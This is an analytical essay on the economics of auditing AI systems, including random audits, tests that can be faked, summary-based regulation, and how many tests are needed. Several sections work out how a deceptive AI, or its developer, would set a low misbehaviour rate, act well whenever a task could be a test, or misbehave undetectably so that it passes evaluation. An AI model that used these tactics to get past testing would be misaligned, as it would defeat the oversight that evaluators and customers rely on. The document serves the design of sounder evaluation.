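The evaluator would not keep ignoring the cursory check. Suppose everyone is playing the old equilibrium, in which 7% of systems are blatantly bad and none are subtly bad. A cursory check would then catch every bad system for 2 instead of 7, raising her payoff from 16.25 to 21.25, so any evaluator would switch to it. Once developers noticed, they would switch to the subtly bad system, which earns 100 for as long as nobody looks closely. Evaluators would return to the thorough check only when subtly bad systems had become common enough to make it worthwhile.

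The harm comes from how common that has to be. In the old equilibrium, a thorough check saves 100 whenever it catches something, so bad systems need to make up only 7/100 of the total to justify its cost. Once the cursory check can deal with the blatantly bad systems, the extra 5 for a thorough check has to pay for itself on subtly bad systems alone, and each of those does only 60 of harm. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂, and the two bad systems do harm L₁ (blatant) and L₂ (subtle), the total share of bad systems is

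c₁/L₁ + (c₂ − c₁)/L₂,

compared with c₂/L₁ when only the thorough check exists. With these numbers, the total is 10.3% instead of 7%.

The cursory check therefore hurts the evaluator only if the subtle misbehaviour does less harm than the blatant kind. If both did 100 units of harm, the total would be 7% with or without the cursory check, and her payoff would stay at 16.25. If the skimming did 125 units, perhaps because nobody noticed it for years, the total would fall to 6% and her payoff would rise to 16.50. It is not obvious which case is more realistic, because a subtle fault usually does less damage per day but also tends to last longer.

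The cursory check does harm when subtle misbehavior earns the developer more than honesty but less than blatant misbehavior. If the subtly bad system earned the developer less than 25, the developer would have no reason to supply it. The evaluator would then use only the cursory check and blind trust, and would earn 22.50, far more than without the cursory check. If the subtly bad system earned more than 150, the developer would never supply the blatantly bad one, and the cursory check would be useless.

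In this example, the earlier advice to spend money on making inspection cheaper holds for the thorough check but not for the cursory one. If the thorough check cost 6 instead of 7, the evaluator's payoff would rise from 15.42 to 16.83. But if the cursory check became free, her payoff would fall to 15.08, because evaluators would pay for the thorough check only if a larger share of systems were subtly bad. A public body that wants more honest AI systems should therefore be careful about subsidising quick automated tests, at least where customers can't commit to anything more thorough.

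### Promising a mix of checks

The result reverses if the evaluator can commit to how often she will use each check. Suppose that she announces the equilibrium mix with very slightly more checking, so that neither bad system is quite worth supplying. The developer then always supplies a good system, and she earns almost

25 − 2 × 1/12 − 7 × 3/4 = 19.58.

If she had only the thorough check, she would have to use it just over 5/6 of the time and would earn 19.17. Having the cursory check as well now earns her 0.42 more.

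The saving comes from the fact that the two bad systems take different amounts of checking to deter. Skimming earns only 100, so a thorough check three times in four is enough to deter it. Blatant theft earns 150, so she has to check for it five times in six. With only one kind of inspection, she has to pay 7 for every check. With two, she can use the cursory check for the remaining 1/12 of the time, because those checks only have to deter blatant theft.

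An evaluator who can commit is never worse off for having an extra check, because she can promise not to use it. If she can't commit, the developer knows she will use the cursory check whenever it looks worthwhile.

The evaluator's payoff depends heavily on what she commits to. Suppose a regulator requires every customer to inspect but lets them decide how thoroughly. Blatant theft is then never worthwhile, but customers would choose the cursory check a quarter of the time, which is just enough to keep skimming worthwhile. Subtly bad systems would still make up 8.3% of the total. The evaluator would earn 15.92, which is only half a point more than with no requirement and less than if the cursory check had never existed. Requiring the thorough check every time would give her 18.

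### Why the best audits are random

*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) studies a government that wants to redistribute income and commits in advance to an audit policy. Taxpayers report their incomes, which only they know, and the government can verify any report at a cost. The same analysis applies to an insurer that can investigate its customers' claims. Under very general conditions, the best policy audits some reports at random and rewards taxpayers whose audited reports prove true.

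The saver's game shows why random inspection helps. Promising to inspect just over 5/6 of the time keeps the developer honest and costs the inspector less than promising to inspect every time. The two-check example also randomizes the depth of the inspection.

Rewarding honesty would also work here, though this is more surprising. Suppose only the blatantly bad system is available and the developer pays the saver 25 in advance. She pays back 37.5 whenever an inspection finds a good system. If she inspects two thirds of the time, an honest developer gets its 25 back on average, while a dishonest one loses it. The dishonest developer then earns 150 × 1/3 − 25 = 25, the same as an honest one. An inspection rate just over 2/3 is therefore enough to make honesty more profitable, and the saver earns 20.33 instead of 19.17.

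But the reward makes her promise harder to keep. Each inspection of a good system now costs her 44.5 instead of 7, so she is more tempted to skip it. Anyone who relies on random audits needs some way to make them credible. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that it is extremely difficult to monitor whether a principal sticks to a random policy. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can match the results of full commitment by handing its audit policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme.

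*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who cannot commit to auditing in advance. The principal buys goods from an agent who may lie about the cost of producing them, so the contract has to give the agent a reason to be honest and the principal a reason to carry out the audit. Some dishonesty remains, as in the saver's game, and the principal audits more often than it would with commitment. It also orders more from a high-cost agent than it would if it knew the true cost. In the saver's game, by contrast, commitment would raise the inspection rate slightly, from 5/6 in equilibrium to just above that. Khalil's result differs because the principal can also change the contract.

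Random audits remain optimal in some newer models that limit the auditor in other ways. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a principal who divides a good among several agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much of the good as possible. The best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to how much each agent receives.

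In the tax model, chance determines the taxpayer's income and the taxpayer chooses only what to report, whereas an AI developer chooses the system itself. This makes little difference to the case for random inspection, because in both settings dishonesty benefits the person being inspected only if nobody checks. A more important difference is that audits in these models always find the truth, so the models do not cover a developer who can choose a form of misbehaviour that the audit will miss.

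### Tests that a developer can fake

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a version of this problem. Its main example is car emissions, where manufacturers have used software that lowers emissions only during tests. In the model, a product has a true quality s, which can be positive or negative. The evaluator gains s by approving the product and 0 by rejecting it, so she wants to approve it only if s is at least 0. The developer gains 1 from approval whatever the quality. The evaluator publishes a test and commits to it. The developer can then secretly make a product of quality s look like one of quality t, but this reduces the developer's payoff by an amount that increases with the distance between s and t.

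An invented example shows how the best test works. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10, and products above 0 are acceptable. Approval is worth 1 to the developer and each point of faking takes away 0.2, so no developer will fake more than five points. If the evaluator sets the pass mark at 0, unacceptable products with a quality above −5 can also pass, and their developers still gain from faking. If she sets it at 5, all the acceptable products pass and none of the others do. A product of quality 3 then needs two points of faking, which takes away only 0.4, so its developer will fake them. A product of quality −1 needs six points, which would take away 1.2, more than approval is worth.

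So the evaluator gets what she wants, but only because some developers of acceptable products cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, and they prove that every optimal test relies on it. If she approved every product that measured 0 or more, developers of unacceptable products would fake their way to approval. A higher standard makes faking worthwhile only for developers whose products are already acceptable.

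This stops working perfectly if faking is cheaper. At 0.08 per point, developers of products with a quality above −2.5 can profit by faking even a score of 10. The best test then keeps the pass mark at 10 but approves products that measure lower with a probability just high enough to make faking pointless. For a product of quality −1, faking 11 points costs 0.88, which leaves a profit of 0.12. The test therefore approves a product that measures −1 with a probability of 12%, so its developer gains nothing by faking. The evaluator accepts 12% of these products instead of all of them.

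The general rule is to approve a product that measures at least ŝ with probability p, and one that measures s < ŝ with probability

max{p − γc(ŝ|s), 0},

where γc(ŝ|s) is the cost of making quality s look like ŝ. Developers below the standard are then indifferent between faking and not faking, and the model assumes that they choose what suits the evaluator. When faking is very cheap, the best test also lowers p below 1, so it sometimes rejects acceptable products as well. When faking is free, a test provides no useful information at all, unless the evaluator can detect the faking.

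If the evaluator can see how much a developer has faked, she can do better with several grades than with pass or fail. Each grade becomes weaker evidence as faking increases, so a developer that fakes more than she expects risks turning an approval into a rejection. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this helps most when faking takes little effort.

In the two-check example, subtlety works like a faking cost because the developer must give up 50 of the 150 it could have stolen to get past the cursory check. If it had to give up more than 125, the cursory check would be enough and the evaluator would earn 22.50. She may therefore gain more from a quick test that makes the developer give up a lot to fool it than from one that is only cheap to run.

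The advice to set the pass mark higher than necessary also seems useful for AI systems, since developers can tune a system to do well on a known test. But a higher pass mark also makes developers of acceptable systems spend money on tuning that benefits nobody. The advice to approve some unacceptable products applies less well to AI, because the model treats quality as a matter of luck. A developer that could choose its system's quality might supply an unacceptable one because it had a 12% chance of approval.

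The model also requires less of the evaluator than the saver's game does. She loses nothing by running the test, so she isn't tempted to skip it. She doesn't have to commit to following its recommendation either, because approving is in her interest whenever the test recommends it.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

Sometimes the evaluator can't check a system thoroughly because it is too complex for her to understand in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator in this position. A lender builds an algorithm that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The regulator's goals differ slightly from the lender's. For example, she may want smaller gaps between ethnic groups or better predictions during a recession. She can see only a simple summary of the algorithm, and she can forbid any algorithm whose summary she doesn't like.

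In the main version of the model, the summary is a linear regression of the algorithm's predictions on a few chosen variables. The lender wants to minimize the squared prediction error. In equilibrium, the algorithm follows the regulator's preferences on everything the summary covers and the lender's preferences on the rest. In one example, a company lets a manager score job applicants with an algorithm but sees only how the score depends on having a college degree. The company can control how much a degree counts, but the manager can still mark applicants down for gaps in their CVs, which may put women at a disadvantage.

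The regulator could instead insist on an algorithm simple enough for her to understand completely. She would then control everything, but the predictions would be worse. Blattner and colleagues show when this is worthwhile. Let f be the lender's ideal algorithm and f* the regulator's. If the two disagree about the right prediction for a given applicant, complex algorithms with a summary are better for the regulator if and only if

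the unexplained part of (f − f*) is smaller than the unexplained part of f*.

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary fails to capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple algorithm fails to capture. Both are average squared errors. The regulator should allow the complex algorithm unless the disagreement is large and complicated.

She should also choose the summary to fit the disagreement. Many tools for explaining AI systems are designed to capture as much of the system's average behaviour as possible. Suppose that half of all applicants have a degree and 30% have gaps in their CV, and that both facts matter equally for the prediction. The degree then accounts for more of the variation in scores (a variance of 0.25, against 0.21 for the gaps), so such a tool will report on the degree. If the company and the manager disagree only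 about the gaps, that summary is useless to the company, but a summary of the gaps would resolve the disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call the better choice a *targeted explainer*.

They test this on about 300,000 credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables each. They train a complex model to predict repayment and work out what a lender would do under each rule. An unregulated lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who do not belong to an ethnic minority. A general summary reduces this gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one to almost zero. Forcing the lender to use a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point and makes the predictions considerably worse. No lender took part, so these figures are estimates of what a lender with the assumed goals would choose, and they leave out any attempt to mislead the regulator.

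Much like the developer in the two-check example, the lender in this model follows the regulator's wishes where she can see and its own elsewhere. But the model leaves out the shift from blatant to subtle misbehaviour. When the regulator restricts the part she can see, the lender doesn't change the part she can't see, because the assumption about squared errors lets it treat the two separately. A developer that wants a certain amount of money is more likely to make up for what it loses in one place by taking more in another.

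The regulator also commits to her rule before the lender chooses its algorithm. A better summary therefore can't hurt her, just as the cursory check can't hurt an evaluator who commits to her mix of checks.

Targeting works only if the regulator knows what she and the lender disagree about. In the lending data, she knows this because she starts with a specific concern about ethnic groups or recessions. But a customer who suspects an AI developer of dishonesty may not know where to look. If the customer announces that her check will focus on trading fees, the developer can skim from the exchange rates instead.

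## A system that misbehaves rarely, and the number of tests needed

So far we have assumed that a check of the right kind always exposes a bad system. Ordinary testing is less reliable, because a test shows only what the system did during that test. An AI assistant that skims from one trade in a thousand, at random, has about a 90% chance of passing a test of a hundred trades.

Kovařík and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a coding assistant that may write insecure code. The evaluator gives it 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it passes them all. Customers then use it 10,000 times. An honest system always writes secure code, and before the tests the evaluator considers an honest system and a bad one equally likely.

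### A fixed rate of misbehaviour

Suppose that a bad system writes insecure code 1% of the time, at random, in tests and in real use alike. Its chance of passing all the tests is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. After a clean result, the odds are therefore 23,000 to one that the system is honest. A bad system that did get through would write insecure code about 100 times, but this would hardly ever happen.

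The argument is sound if the 1% comes from something like a programming bug, whose rate doesn't depend on how many tests the evaluator runs. But a developer that knows about the 1,000 tests would choose a lower rate.

### The developer's best rate

Let N be the number of tests and p the rate at which the system misbehaves. Suppose for now that the developer earns 1 from each harmful output and nothing from honest use. It earns p per use on average if the evaluator releases the system, and the chance of that is (1 − p)ᴺ. So it wants to maximise

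(1 − p)ᴺ × p.

A higher p earns more from each use but makes release less likely. The derivative is zero when 1 − p = Np, which gives

p = 1/(N + 1).

With 1,000 tests, the best rate is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. The system then has a 37% chance of passing and produces about ten harmful outputs after release. The table compares this with other rates.

| Misbehaviour rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Harmful outputs in 10,000 uses, after release | Average, counting failed tests as zero |
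|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 50 | 0.3 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

Kovařík and colleagues attribute this choice to the AI itself, which may have goals of its own and can't tell a test from real use. The same mathematics describes a developer that picks the rate and ships a system with no goals at all. In both cases, the evaluator sees only the test results.

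### Income from honest use

Most developers also earn something when their system behaves well. Let this honest income be u per use, with a harmful output still worth 1. The developer now maximises

(1 − p)ᴺ × [p + (1 − p)u].

A perfectly behaved system always passes and earns u per use. If the developer adds a very small misbehaviour rate p, it gains p(1 − u) per use, because some honest uses become harmful ones. But the chance of release falls by about Np, which loses it Npu. Misbehaviour is therefore not worthwhile if Nu is at least 1 − u, which means

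u ≥ 1/(N + 1).

With 1,000 tests, the developer prefers a perfectly behaved system if an honest use earns it at least a thousandth of what a harmful one does. In the saver's game, an honest deal earns the developer a sixth of what theft does (25 against 150), so five tests would be enough to deter it from choosing a system that steals at random.

Below the threshold, the best rate is 1 − N/[(N + 1)(1 − u)], which is close to 1/(N + 1) − u. The formula also covers a developer that loses money on honest use, perhaps because it sells the system below cost in order to plant security holes. With 1,000 tests, the results are:

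| Honest income per use | Best misbehaviour rate | Chance of passing | Harmful outputs after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

### What more tests achieve

If honest use earns the developer nothing, more tests hardly improve the evaluator's chance of catching a bad system. A bad system has a 37% chance of passing with either 100 or 10,000 tests, because the developer lowers the misbehaviour rate as the number of tests goes up. But with more tests, the systems that pass do less harm. They produce about 99 harmful outputs in 10,000 uses with 100 tests, and about one with 10,000 tests.

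The number of tests therefore has to grow with the number of uses. If customers used the coding assistant ten million times instead of 10,000, a bad system that had passed 1,000 tests would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs.

If honest use is profitable, extra tests reduce harm only until N reaches 1/u − 1, after which the developer has no reason to misbehave. The number of tests this takes depends on what a harmful output is worth. If an honest use earns a cent and a security hole in a customer's software sells for $100,000, the evaluator needs about ten million tests. She would need fewer if honest use were more profitable or security holes were harder to sell, so she could also try to change u.

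Adding tests is most effective for catching a developer that loses money on honest use. In the first row of the table, the system has to misbehave about 1% of the time to break even, so the developer can't keep lowering the rate. The system's chance of passing is 14% with 100 tests but only 1 in 57,000 with 1,000.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse this case in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. They too treat the AI as choosing the rate, and assume that it would rather not be used at all than behave well. They prove that its chance of passing always falls as the number of tests increases, and approaches zero. They call this effect *screening*. The other effect of tests, which they call *disciplining*, is that a bad system behaves well more often in order to pass.

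### Promising to be strict

A bad system that behaves well most of the time may still be worth having. Suppose each piece of secure code gains the evaluator 1 and each insecure piece loses her 20. If the developer loses 0.01 on each honest use, it will accept a misbehaviour rate as low as about 1%. At that rate, the evaluator gains an average of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 per use, so she would be worse off rejecting the system.

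With many tests, the evaluator can do better than requiring a perfect score. Chen and colleagues show that she should set the pass mark very slightly below the best behaviour the developer is willing to supply, here about 99%. The developer then supplies a system that just meets the standard, and almost every system passes.

But she has to commit to this pass mark. A system that misbehaved 3% of the time would fail, yet she would still gain 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 per use by accepting it. A developer that expects her to accept a failing system will make its system worse until she gains nothing, at a misbehavior rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. Without commitment, she therefore earns no more than she would if she could identify and reject every bad system. The difficult promise here is to turn down a system she would rather accept, whereas in the saver's game it was to pay for an inspection.

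She doesn't need to make this promise if bad systems are never worth having. Rejecting a system after one failed test is then in her own interest, and Chen and colleagues show that running many tests works almost as well without commitment as with it. But tests are free in their model. If she has to pay for them and expects developers to be honest, she will again be tempted to skip them.

### When the system can tell tests from use

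All these results assume that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it can always tell the two apart, passing the tests is no evidence of honesty, although Kovařík and colleagues note that passing still shows the system can write secure code.

Chen and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to make tests look like real use and to restart the system from the same state each time, so it has no record of earlier runs. Game theorists call this lack of memory *imperfect recall*. An evaluator can easily impose it on a program that it can copy, which would be hard to do with a human employee.

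If the system remembers earlier runs, the evaluator can keep the number of tests uncertain instead. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 999 at random and runs that many tests before release. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the system performs one real task after release, and honest behaviour on that task brings a loss. A bad system then does best to misbehave on its very first run, so she catches it unless she drew a zero, which happens one time in 1,000.

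This works only if she can commit to the draw. When she draws a zero, she has to release an untested system, knowing that it will certainly misbehave if it is bad, so she would rather run a test first. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, tests of a system with perfect memory are worthless, and she may as well decide based on what she already believed. If the system has imperfect recall, tests remain useful even if she can't commit.

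### Situations that occur only in use

A more realistic system can sometimes tell whether it is in a test or in real use. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues introduce a simple model of this, which Kovařík and colleagues call *truth-or-nothing*. On each task, the system observes something that could occur only in a test, something that could occur only in real use, or nothing informative. It misbehaves when it knows it is in use and behaves well when it knows it is in a test. It is harder to determine what it does when it observes nothing informative.

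The coding assistant shows how much depends on this. Let Q be the share of real uses that the system can recognise as real, and suppose that it never recognises a test and that honest use earns nothing. If it misbehaves at rate p on all other tasks, the developer's average earnings are

(1 − p)ᴺ × [Q + (1 − Q)p].

This is the formula for honest income, with Q in place of u. So once Q reaches 1/(N + 1), the best system always passes, because it behaves perfectly on every task that could be a test and misbehaves only when it is certain to be in use.

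With 1,000 tests, one recognisable use in 1,000 is enough to reach this point. The system then produces ten harmful outputs after release, the same number as when it couldn't recognise any uses, but its chance of passing rises from 37% to 100%. If one use in 100 is recognisable, the system produces 100 harmful outputs, and the evaluator reaches this point with 99 tests. Further tests have no effect.

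More tests still help if the system can recognise some tests but no real uses. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests. Only about 100 of the 1,000 tests can then catch it misbehaving, so the best misbehaviour rate is about 1%, and a system that passes produces about 100 harmful outputs. The evaluator wastes most of her tests, but doubling their number would halve the harm.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general result. If everything the system can observe in use also occurs in tests with at least some minimum probability, a large enough number of tests will almost certainly expose a bad system that would rather not be in use than behave well. This is because such a system must misbehave fairly often after at least one kind of observation, and that observation will occur repeatedly in testing. The result holds even if the observations are quite informative about whether the system is in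 use, as long as none of them proves that it is.

### Situations that tests rarely reach

The number of tests needed can be very large if the relevant situation is rare in tests. Srivastava (2026) calculates how large in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Black-box testing means trying inputs and looking at the outputs, without examining the system's internal workings. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that fails in snow. The test routes contain hardly any snow, but some customers drive in it every day.

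Let ε be the share of tests that involve the dangerous situation. The chance that m random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. To reduce this chance to η, it is enough to run

m = ln(1/η)/ε

tests. If ε is 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the situation once, and 4,606 tests for a 99% chance.

No method lets her estimate the danger well with far fewer than 1/ε tests. Suppose that snow appears in one test in 10,000 but in half of all real journeys, and that she has to distinguish a safe car from one that always fails in snow. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that she hasn't seen any snow, in which case both cars would have produced the same results. A lower limit proved by Srivastava implies that, for at least one of the two cars, her estimate of the share of dangerous journeys will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average, whatever method she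 uses.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't solve the problem in the worst case. If the dangerous situations follow no pattern that the evaluator could discover, m tests have at most an m × ε chance of finding one, however she chooses them. Srivastava also argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some systems could hide their misbehaviour from any black-box tester with realistic computing power.

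These results describe the worst possible systems and, as acknowledged in the paper, don't imply that typical AI systems are like this. But a developer who chooses the system can aim for the worst case, so these results are more relevant here than they would be for accidental faults.

The paper also recommends looking inside the system, and calculates how many samples an evaluator would need if she had a tool that could detect the dangerous state. With a perfect tool, about 40,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The comparison with black-box testing favours looking inside less than it seems to, because the calculation also assumes that the evaluator has samples from real use, which the black-box tester doesn't have. A black-box tester who had these samples and could recognise harm could run the system on them and count the failures.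 By the standard inequality that the paper's own calculation uses, about 740 runs would give the same accuracy.

So it may be more useful to make the tests resemble real use than to run more of them. If half of the test routes were snowy, five tests would give a 97% chance of including at least one snowy route.

### Honest mistakes and unrecognised harm

The coding example also assumes that one failed test proves a system bad, but even honest systems make mistakes. If an honest system accidentally writes insecure code once in 1,000 tasks, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one of the 1,000 tests, so the evaluator will reject most of the systems she wants.

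She could allow up to three failures, so that 98% of honest systems pass, but a dishonest developer's system could then misbehave more often. If that system makes the same honest mistakes and honest use earns nothing, the developer does best by adding deliberate misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.25%. The system then has a 54% chance of passing and produces about 25 deliberately harmful outputs after release, instead of ten. More capable systems should make fewer honest mistakes, which would let the evaluator allow fewer failures.

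The evaluator may also fail to recognise harm when it occurs. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding a third action, *pretend*, to good behaviour and open misbehaviour. Pretending looks exactly like good behaviour to the evaluator, but earns a bad system more than good behaviour and less than open misbehaviour. A bad system therefore never behaves well, because it can always pretend instead.

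By the earlier threshold, the developer's best system pretends all the time if pretending is worth at least 1/(N + 1) as much as open misbehaviour. With 1,000 tests, a security hole that the evaluator can't recognise needs to be worth only a thousandth as much as one she can. The system then passes every test and does some harm in all 10,000 uses. Like the cursory check in the saver's game, the tests push the developer towards misbehaviour that they can't catch.

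The tests may still be worth running. Without them, the developer would choose open misbehaviour every time and earn 10,000. If pretending earns 0.01 per use, the tests reduce the developer's earnings to 100, and if harm is proportional to those earnings, they prevent 99% of the harm. But more tests can't reduce the remaining 1%, which depends on how well the evaluator can judge a piece of code. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the evaluator likes.

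Chen and colleagues note that a mathematical proof is easy to verify, but suggest that the most valuable tasks, such as long projects that involve a lot of planning, may be the hardest to judge and to imitate in a test. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a decision-maker who takes advice from an AI that may be hostile and whose false reports are always plausible enough to escape detection. Its approach, which doesn't depend on tests, is to limit the AI's information and discretion so that bad advice can do only limited damage.

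### Computing the developer's best response

A short calculation gives the best misbehaviour rate when there is one kind of task and a fixed number of tests. Real tests cover many kinds of task, and a failure in one may cost the developer its income from all the others. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compute what a bad system would do in such cases, using a model that allows several scenarios, a random number of tests and repeated use after release. A system may, for example, behave perfectly in one scenario because misbehaving there would endanger larger gains in another.

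Their simplest example already shows why this is difficult. A harmful use earns 10, an honest one earns 1, and a system that fails a test earns nothing. The evaluator runs at most two tests, and before each one there is a 4/5 chance that she goes ahead with it. Otherwise she releases the system immediately. If the system behaves well with probability x, its average earnings are

(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²) × (10 − 9x).

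The first bracket is the chance of release, and the second is what the system earns once released. The best choice is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43. A system that always misbehaves earns only 2, but it would earn slightly less if it behaved well 1% of the time. Someone searching for the best system through small improvements could therefore get stuck at one that always misbehaves.

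In larger problems, no known method is sure to find the best system in reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for systems that no small change would improve. They compare several methods on 61 problems, including testing problems, privacy problems and random ones. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed to finish on testing problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes. *Regret matching*, which keeps shifting probability towards actions that would have earned more, solved a testing problem with four million decision points and outcomes in about seven minutes. In the reported cases where the commercial program found the best answer, the faster methods found an equally good one, but the paper also includes constructed examples where they do arbitrarily badly.

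These calculations are for a fixed testing plan and show how the developer would respond to it. An evaluator could repeat them for several plans and choose the one that leads to the least harm, but she would need to know roughly how much the developer gains from each kind of misbehaviour, which the developer has no reason to tell her.

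## Drawing hidden test tasks at random

A developer can also fail its customers without building any misbehaviour into the system. Suppose an organisation ranks AI assistants by their scores on tasks in English and Spanish, but half of their users write in Hindi or Swahili. A developer that knows which languages count and wants a high rank will spend its whole training budget on English and Spanish. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the developer only needs to know what kind of question to expect.

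*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 manuscript by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes hiding the kind of question as well and drawing the test at random. It carries the footer of NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, but this doesn't show that the conference accepted it. The online copy dates from late June, and reviewing was scheduled to continue into late July, according to NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026).

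### The evaluation game

In this game, a *task* is any way of measuring a system's performance, from a single question to an average over a large dataset. Each task f has a social relevance μ(f), the probability that a user will need it. The value to society of a system θ is its average score

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ),

where f(θ) is the system's score on task f and the sum runs over the set F of all tasks that matter.

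The evaluator wants u(θ) to be high, but she can run only some of the tasks in F. The developer wants a high test score, and it may know of tasks that she doesn't. She first publishes a scoring rule and a method for selecting tasks, and she has to stick to both. The developer then trains a system. After that, the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score. Testing is free in this model, so the evaluator is limited by her knowledge of what to test.

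Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves anything out, she can't be sure of getting the best system. For any system that is not the best on the published tasks, there could be a task outside the set on which it excels, and which matters enough to outweigh everything on the test. Society would then want that system, but the developer would supply a different one. Because the proof allows the missing task to be anything, it doesn't show that every public test does much harm. If training for English also made the assistants good at Swahili, a test in English might be nearly enough.

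Now suppose that the evaluator hides her tasks and scores the system on one of them, drawn at random. The developer has some belief π(f) about how likely each task is to come up, so the score it expects is

Σ π(f) × f(θ).

This is the formula for u(θ) with the developer's belief in place of social relevance. The developer therefore trains for every task it thinks she may draw. If its belief matches social relevance, the system with the highest expected score is also the best one for society.

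In an invented example, four languages are equally relevant. The score in each is 100 times the square root of its share of training effort, so the first hours of training in a language help the most. The evaluator has tasks only in English and Spanish.

| Developer's belief (English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili) | Scores | Average for users | Loss | Theorem's limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
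| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 71, 71, 0, 0 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 200 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 69, 69, 17, 17 | 42.9 | 7.1 | 120 |
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 59, 59, 39, 39 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 25% each | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the developer trains for Hindi and Swahili although the evaluator has no way to test them.

The last column comes from the main theorem about a single draw, which limits the loss to

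4B × TV(μ, π).

Here B is the largest difference that the choice of system can make to the score on any one task (100 in the example). TV is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is 10% in the third row, so the limit is 40 points. The loss cannot exceed B, so the theorem is informative only when the distance is below 25%. A more careful version of the same proof gives 2B instead of 4B, because replacing μ with π changes the difference between two systems' averages by at most 2B × TV. This makes the theorem informative for distances below 50%, but the limit is still far above the losses in the table.

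### How much depends on what the developer believes

Random drawing contributes less to this result than secrecy does. The developer in the model is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its expected score, which is the same whether the evaluator scores one hidden task drawn at random or averages over all of them. If she runs the test only once, she may as well use every task she has and get a more precise score. If the developer knows exactly which tasks she has, a random draw gives it the same incentives as publishing them all, and it won't train for Hindi, for example, if it knows that she can't test Hindi.

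Some of the developer's uncertainty may be well founded. If it knows that she is collecting tasks in four languages but not how far she has got, it is right to prepare for all four. But if she has never thought of a kind of task, the method works for it only if the developer overestimates her. The method works best when the developer is very well informed and believes that she is too. Truong and colleagues point out that developers invest in measuring new capabilities, and give OpenAI's support for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as an example. That makes it plausible that a developer is well informed. It seems less likely to believe that she is too, since a developer that discovers an obscure weakness in its own system has good reason to suspect that nobody outside knows about it.

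In a Nash equilibrium, the developer would correctly anticipate how the evaluator selects her tasks. The theorems here instead assume what the developer believes about that selection and describe its best response to that belief.

The evaluator's promise is easier to keep than the saver's promise to inspect. By the time she draws a task, the developer has finished training and her payoff depends only on the system, so she gains nothing by changing the draw. But if she also wants an accurate score, she will be tempted to use more tasks than she announced, which matters if she plans to test again.

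### What repeated tests give away

Leaderboards, which rank systems by their test scores, do test again, sometimes every week. Their users also want scores that don't depend too much on luck. If the evaluator averages over k tasks drawn from a collection of N, the variance of the score is

(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the system's scores on individual tasks. When k is much smaller than N, this is close to σ²/k. But the developer sees the k tasks after each round and learns what she tends to draw.

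Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a belief that matches social relevance and updates it by Bayes' rule. After m observed tasks, its new belief gives a weight of m/(m + |F|) to what it has seen and the rest to what it believed at the start, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. The loss is then at most

4Bm/(m + |F|).

The table applies both formulas to a case with 1,000 relevant tasks, of which the evaluator can draw 500, and a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column is calculated from the theorem and does not appear in the manuscript. It shows when the limit reaches B and so no longer rules anything out.

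| Tasks per round | Typical error in the score | Rounds before the limit is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 333 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 33 |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 3 |

A weekly leaderboard that draws ten tasks would reach that point after 33 rounds, or about eight months. With 2B in place of 4B, it would take 100 rounds. Drawing one task a week would keep the limit informative for more than six years, but the 20-point error would make the ranking nearly useless. Drawing so few tasks would also reward developers for submitting many variants and reporting the luckiest.

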